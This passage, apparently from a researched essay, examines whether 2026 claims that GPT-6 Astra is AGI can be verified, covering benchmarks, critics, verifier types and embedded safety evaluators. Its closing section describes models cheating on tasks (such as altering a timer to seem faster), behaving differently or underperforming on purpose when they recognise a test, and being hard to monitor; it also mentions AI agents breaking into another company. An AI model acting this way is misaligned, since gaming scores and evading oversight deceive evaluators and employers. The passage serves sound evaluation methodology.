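This is a good argument for employers whose work looks like those tasks. It is less helpful for testing a claim of generality, because you can't tell from a low score on a long task whether the model lacks an ability or loses it along the way. The parts of a long task also tend to be related. A business project's final report depends on its spreadsheet, whereas algebra done earlier in the day is irrelevant to reviewing contracts. A model could handle changes between related parts of a project well and changes between unrelated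 subjects badly.

The evidence for small effects comes from short sessions, but replaying long work histories could extend it to a whole working day. OpenAI or another developer would take several hundred such histories from real work, add the same new questions to the end of each, and compare each model's answers with those it gives in fresh sessions. If the leading models stayed within three points of their fresh-session scores on common pairs after several hours, standard evaluations could reasonably leave transitions out. A loss of ten points on a common pair, or losses that differ enough between models to change their ranking, would show that fresh-session scores mislead buyers.

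To find out whether long tasks already capture the losses, a tester could run each task in two ways: in a single session, and with a harness that opens a fresh session whenever the kind of work changes and carries over only the files. A higher score with fresh sessions would mean that the single-session score already included a loss, whether from the change of work or from the length of the session. AA-Briefcase would suit this test, but its 91 tasks are too few for a precise answer. If each task counted as passed or failed, and 10% of the results differed between the two conditions, the comparison would reliably detect only a gap of nine percentage points or more.

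## Has any claim of AGI been verified, and who could verify one?

Nobody has verified a claim of AGI. Most of the well-known claims of 2026 couldn't have been verified as stated, because the people who made them left out the definition, the threshold or which model they meant.

### From accumulated evidence to "AGI has arrived"

In a 2026 essay in *Nature*, Chen and colleagues argued that AGI was already here, based on accumulated evidence rather than one decisive test. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, their critics Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe the case as resting largely on benchmark performance, including success at the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

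Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if each would be wrong for a different reason. Ten high benchmark scores don't add up this way if the developer trained the model for all ten, because the same training could have inflated every score.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that AGI used to mean flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that no system has met this standard. They also point out that benchmarks can easily mislead. The chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. In recent medical studies, models kept answering accurately when key inputs were missing, but became unstable after minor changes to the data.

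Their economic evidence is less convincing. They cite an estimate that AI-driven automation will raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. But that figure depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as what AI can do. The job-task studies they cite are from 2023, so those studies don't cover the models of 2026.

They also argue that matching human behaviour isn't enough, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons can learn to distinguish photographs that show people from those that don't, and can do this with new pictures, but nobody concludes that they reason abstractly. In another study, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as people did. But when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people withheld judgment while the models stayed confident.

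The news example partly weakens the argument, because researchers found the difference by observing more behaviour, and a broader test would have found it too. If no behaviour could count as evidence of general intelligence, nobody could test whether AGI has been achieved, and the critics couldn't show that it hasn't.

In March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. Fortune (2026) reported that Fridman had offered him an unusual definition of AGI as an AI that could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. People could observe that result, but one successful company would show little about the breadth of the AI's abilities. In September, an analyst told Fortune (2026) that the idea was hypothetical until an agent, or one person with a model, had built such a business.

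Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Fried, he told reporters "I think it might be about this model" when discussing whether Astra marked the arrival of AGI. The AGI Society quotes a firmer statement: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Brockman was vaguer about which system had reached AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". He thought OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" with one of them. A tester can't check a claim that might be about any of three models, one of them unreleased. A survey could show whether most people would call Astra AGI, but it would measure how people use the term rather than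 what Astra can do.

It is also unclear which definition Brockman had in mind. The AGI Society found none in his remarks, but The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he used the one in OpenAI's charter. The article describes that definition as systems generally smarter than humans, which isn't the charter's wording.

On 6 September, Huang posted on X: "AGI has arrived. Congratulations @OpenAI team." Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* prints the full post, which also mentions the 100,000 or so Nvidia chips used to train Astra, the four years since ChatGPT and another 400,000 chips to come. None of this shows how well Astra performs. Huang gave no definition of AGI and didn't mention the billion-dollar company. The Next Web notes that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. That financial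 interest is a good reason to want independent evidence, though it doesn't make him wrong.

### Which tests had Astra taken?

On 10 September, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. It found that none of these tests is generally accepted.

Astra had results on several recent benchmarks. ARC Prize had run ARC-AGI-3 independently, and OpenAI had reported scores such as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. For two older proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could list only evidence from earlier GPT models. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it.

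Evidence from an earlier model is a reasonable basis for a guess about Astra, but it can't verify a claim about Astra, because a new model can be worse than its predecessor. Astra was worse than its predecessor on several tests.

No evaluation directly tested Astra on other proposed aspects of general intelligence. Some older proposed tests would be hard to run on a language model. The Wozniak Coffee Test, for instance, requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, so Astra would need a robot body.

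The society also warns against crediting one model with another's results. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. If a company could pool results from different models, it could build a perfect capability profile out of five specialised models, none of which is general.

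Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AGI claims, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, proposed a test of ten very different tasks. They agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of an unfamiliar film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and making a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

Marcus replied to Huang that Astra met only one or two of the ten tasks, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. He said Huang's post tried to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". But his count appears to be his own judgement, and he has long argued that AGI is not close. An outside examiner would have to run the tasks to settle the count.

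The test has a fixed list of tasks and a pass threshold, which Brockman's and Huang's claims lack. But hardly any human could pass it, because few people could make a Nobel-level discovery or write a prize-winning book, so a system that fails could still be as general as an ordinary adult. A pass would not be conclusive either. If the ten tasks were a random sample, a system that succeeded at eight could still fail about half of all such tasks. The tasks are deliberately hard, so a pass would count for more than that, but nobody can say how much more.

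### Assessments after the launch

Experts who looked at Astra after the launch disagreed, mostly because they had different ideas of AGI. Musser interviewed three of them for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because their abilities were already open-ended. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

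Goertzel's first observation is an odd reason to deny that Astra is AGI, because a system that could do everything an expert can do, and faster, would meet any definition based on matching humans. But one user's experience covers only the work he happened to give the system.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. Even if he is right, an AGI claim could still be verified by a set of tests with a published rule for combining them, much as a driving licence requires both a theory test and a road test.

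The consultancy Forrester judged Astra by criteria it had published 13 months earlier, which is better practice than choosing them after seeing the results. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Forrester concludes that Astra just met two of the three criteria. Astra wrote its own software tools, and it learned from its mistakes while playing ARC-AGI-3, though Forrester adds that this learning disappears when the run ends. Meeting two of three criteria supports the headline only if the third was never required, and a single benchmark is narrow evidence for the claim about learning.

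In October, Live Science reported that OpenAI had changed some of its figures for Astra around the launch. A draft for journalists listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the published page listed 99.9%. This change probably has an innocent explanation, because ARC Prize's results for the Provider Adapter harness include both scores, 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI seems to have switched to the higher one. It also changed Astra's published hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy attributed the shifting figures to repeated testing under slightly different conditions in search of the highest score.

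### The panel for OpenAI and Microsoft

For a while, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Under those terms, agreed in October 2025, OpenAI was to keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI.

The companies later revised the agreement. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from the Astra briefing in which a journalist asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The panel seems never to have ruled on a declaration, since OpenAI hadn't formally made one.

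The arrangement was useful because OpenAI would have gained from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft would have lost, so each had a reason to argue over the definition and the evidence. Nothing has replaced that incentive. Without the contract, a company can announce an "AGI era" and no one can demand proof. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

### Who could do the checking

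A verifier needs enough access to run the tests properly, no stake in the outcome, knowledge of the domains, and the freedom to publish the results if the system fails, and nobody currently has all four.

| Possible verifier | Access | Independence | Expertise | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete, including training data and old versions | Lowest, since it sells the model | Knows the model best | Complete, including the power to leave results out |
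| A benchmark organisation | Usually the model as customers get it | Fairly high, if the developer doesn't fund it | Deep, but often in one kind of test | High for its own scores |
| A government institute | Depends on the law or on the developer's consent | No sales to protect, but political pressure is possible | Depends on its staff and mission | Secrecy rules may limit it |
| An embedded outside evaluator | Potentially the best of any outsider | Depends on who sets the terms | Currently mostly in AI safety | Depends on the contract |
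| An academic panel | Usually only released models | High, if its members have no financial ties | Can cover many domains | High, unless members sign secrecy agreements |

Developers have to be involved in verification, because only they can show what a model trained on. But a developer that also runs the tests can choose the setting, the harness and which benchmarks to report.

A benchmark organisation can help check a developer's claims, as ARC Prize did by publishing Astra's lower score next to the one OpenAI advertised. But ARC Prize can vouch only for performance on its own kind of game.

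Governments could require access by law, but they haven't set up a way to verify AGI. In *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, Constantin (2026) reports that Brockman cited a US government review of Astra, but the review is voluntary and explicitly isn't a clearance for release. Constantin also reports that Europe has no check before release.

An academic panel could have lawyers, mathematicians and doctors judge work in their own fields. Academics can publish unflattering results, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they gave GPT-5 only 57% on the ten-domain score. But they may still have conflicts of interest. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that a United Nations panel on AI had close links to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. This is one outlet's investigation,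 although its headline says that the UN acknowledged conflicts. Anyone setting up an AGI panel should publish its members' funding before they see any results.

### What embedded evaluators can see and say

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for a time. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like" access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, whose terms thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

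| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
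| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

All four are looking at safety and will not test whether a model is AGI. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also describes safety as the purpose of outside assessments. The same kind of access would still help verify an AGI claim. Being able to search the training data would let an assessor look for contamination, and being able to identify the exact version would let them check that customers get the model that passed.

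Critics think the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

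Internal messages can be relevant even to a test of algebra or law. If a company ran an evaluation 20 times and published the best result, its staff would know, but an outsider who saw only the final logs might not.

Limited time also makes verification difficult. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, outside researchers spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An evaluator checking thousands of answers in 50 domains would face the same problem.

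An evaluator's right to publish matters as much as its access. Apollo's terms are fairly good on this point. OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

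*Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion piece in the Financial Express, proposes a sensible general rule. Evaluators would control their technical conclusions, and companies could correct errors and flag security risks. An independent reviewer would decide what to withhold, and the reasons for each redaction would be recorded. Disputes over what to withhold should be rare for an AGI claim, because publishing a result such as a low score in contract law poses little security risk.

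### When the model cheats

Even a skilled evaluator with good access may not reach a single answer. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final model, the model's raw chain of thought, and a version METR calls "railfree". In exchange, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

METR estimated Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated.

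Cheating means getting the reward for a task without doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to make a program faster might alter the timer. An invented example shows why the scoring rule matters so much. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length, completes 30 honestly, cheats on 40 and fails 30:

| How the tester treats cheating | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
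| As failure | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Leaves those runs out | 30 / 60 | 50% |
| As success | 70 / 100 | 70% |

The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. Although the model does the same thing in all three cases, these tasks are longer than its horizon under the first rule, equal to it under the second, and shorter under the third.

Counting cheating as failure is the best rule for a claim that a system can replace an employee, because an employer who asked for a faster program gains nothing if the system alters the timer instead. This rule may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Excluding the runs in which the model cheated assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, when it may have cheated mainly on the ones it couldn't solve. Counting cheating as success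 measures how well the model satisfies the scoring software. A verifier should choose the rule before testing and also publish the results under the other two.

The tester also has to notice the cheating, because any undetected cheating counts as an honest success. Reading the model's reasoning helps, but OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. It might try harder than it would for a customer, follow rules more carefully, or deliberately do badly if it has learned that a high score leads to restrictions. A tester who sees only the score can't distinguish these changes in behaviour from a real difference in ability. Tidy instructions and made-up company names can reveal a test even when its name is hidden.

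Evaluators can mix test questions into ordinary work and compare the scores with those from an obvious exam. If the model scores 85 in law on the exam and 75 on equally difficult questions that look like a customer's, the lower score is the better guide for an employer. Embedded evaluators are well placed to do this because they may be able to see how a company's staff use the model. An outsider with only the public version would have to invent realistic work, and the model might recognize it as a test.
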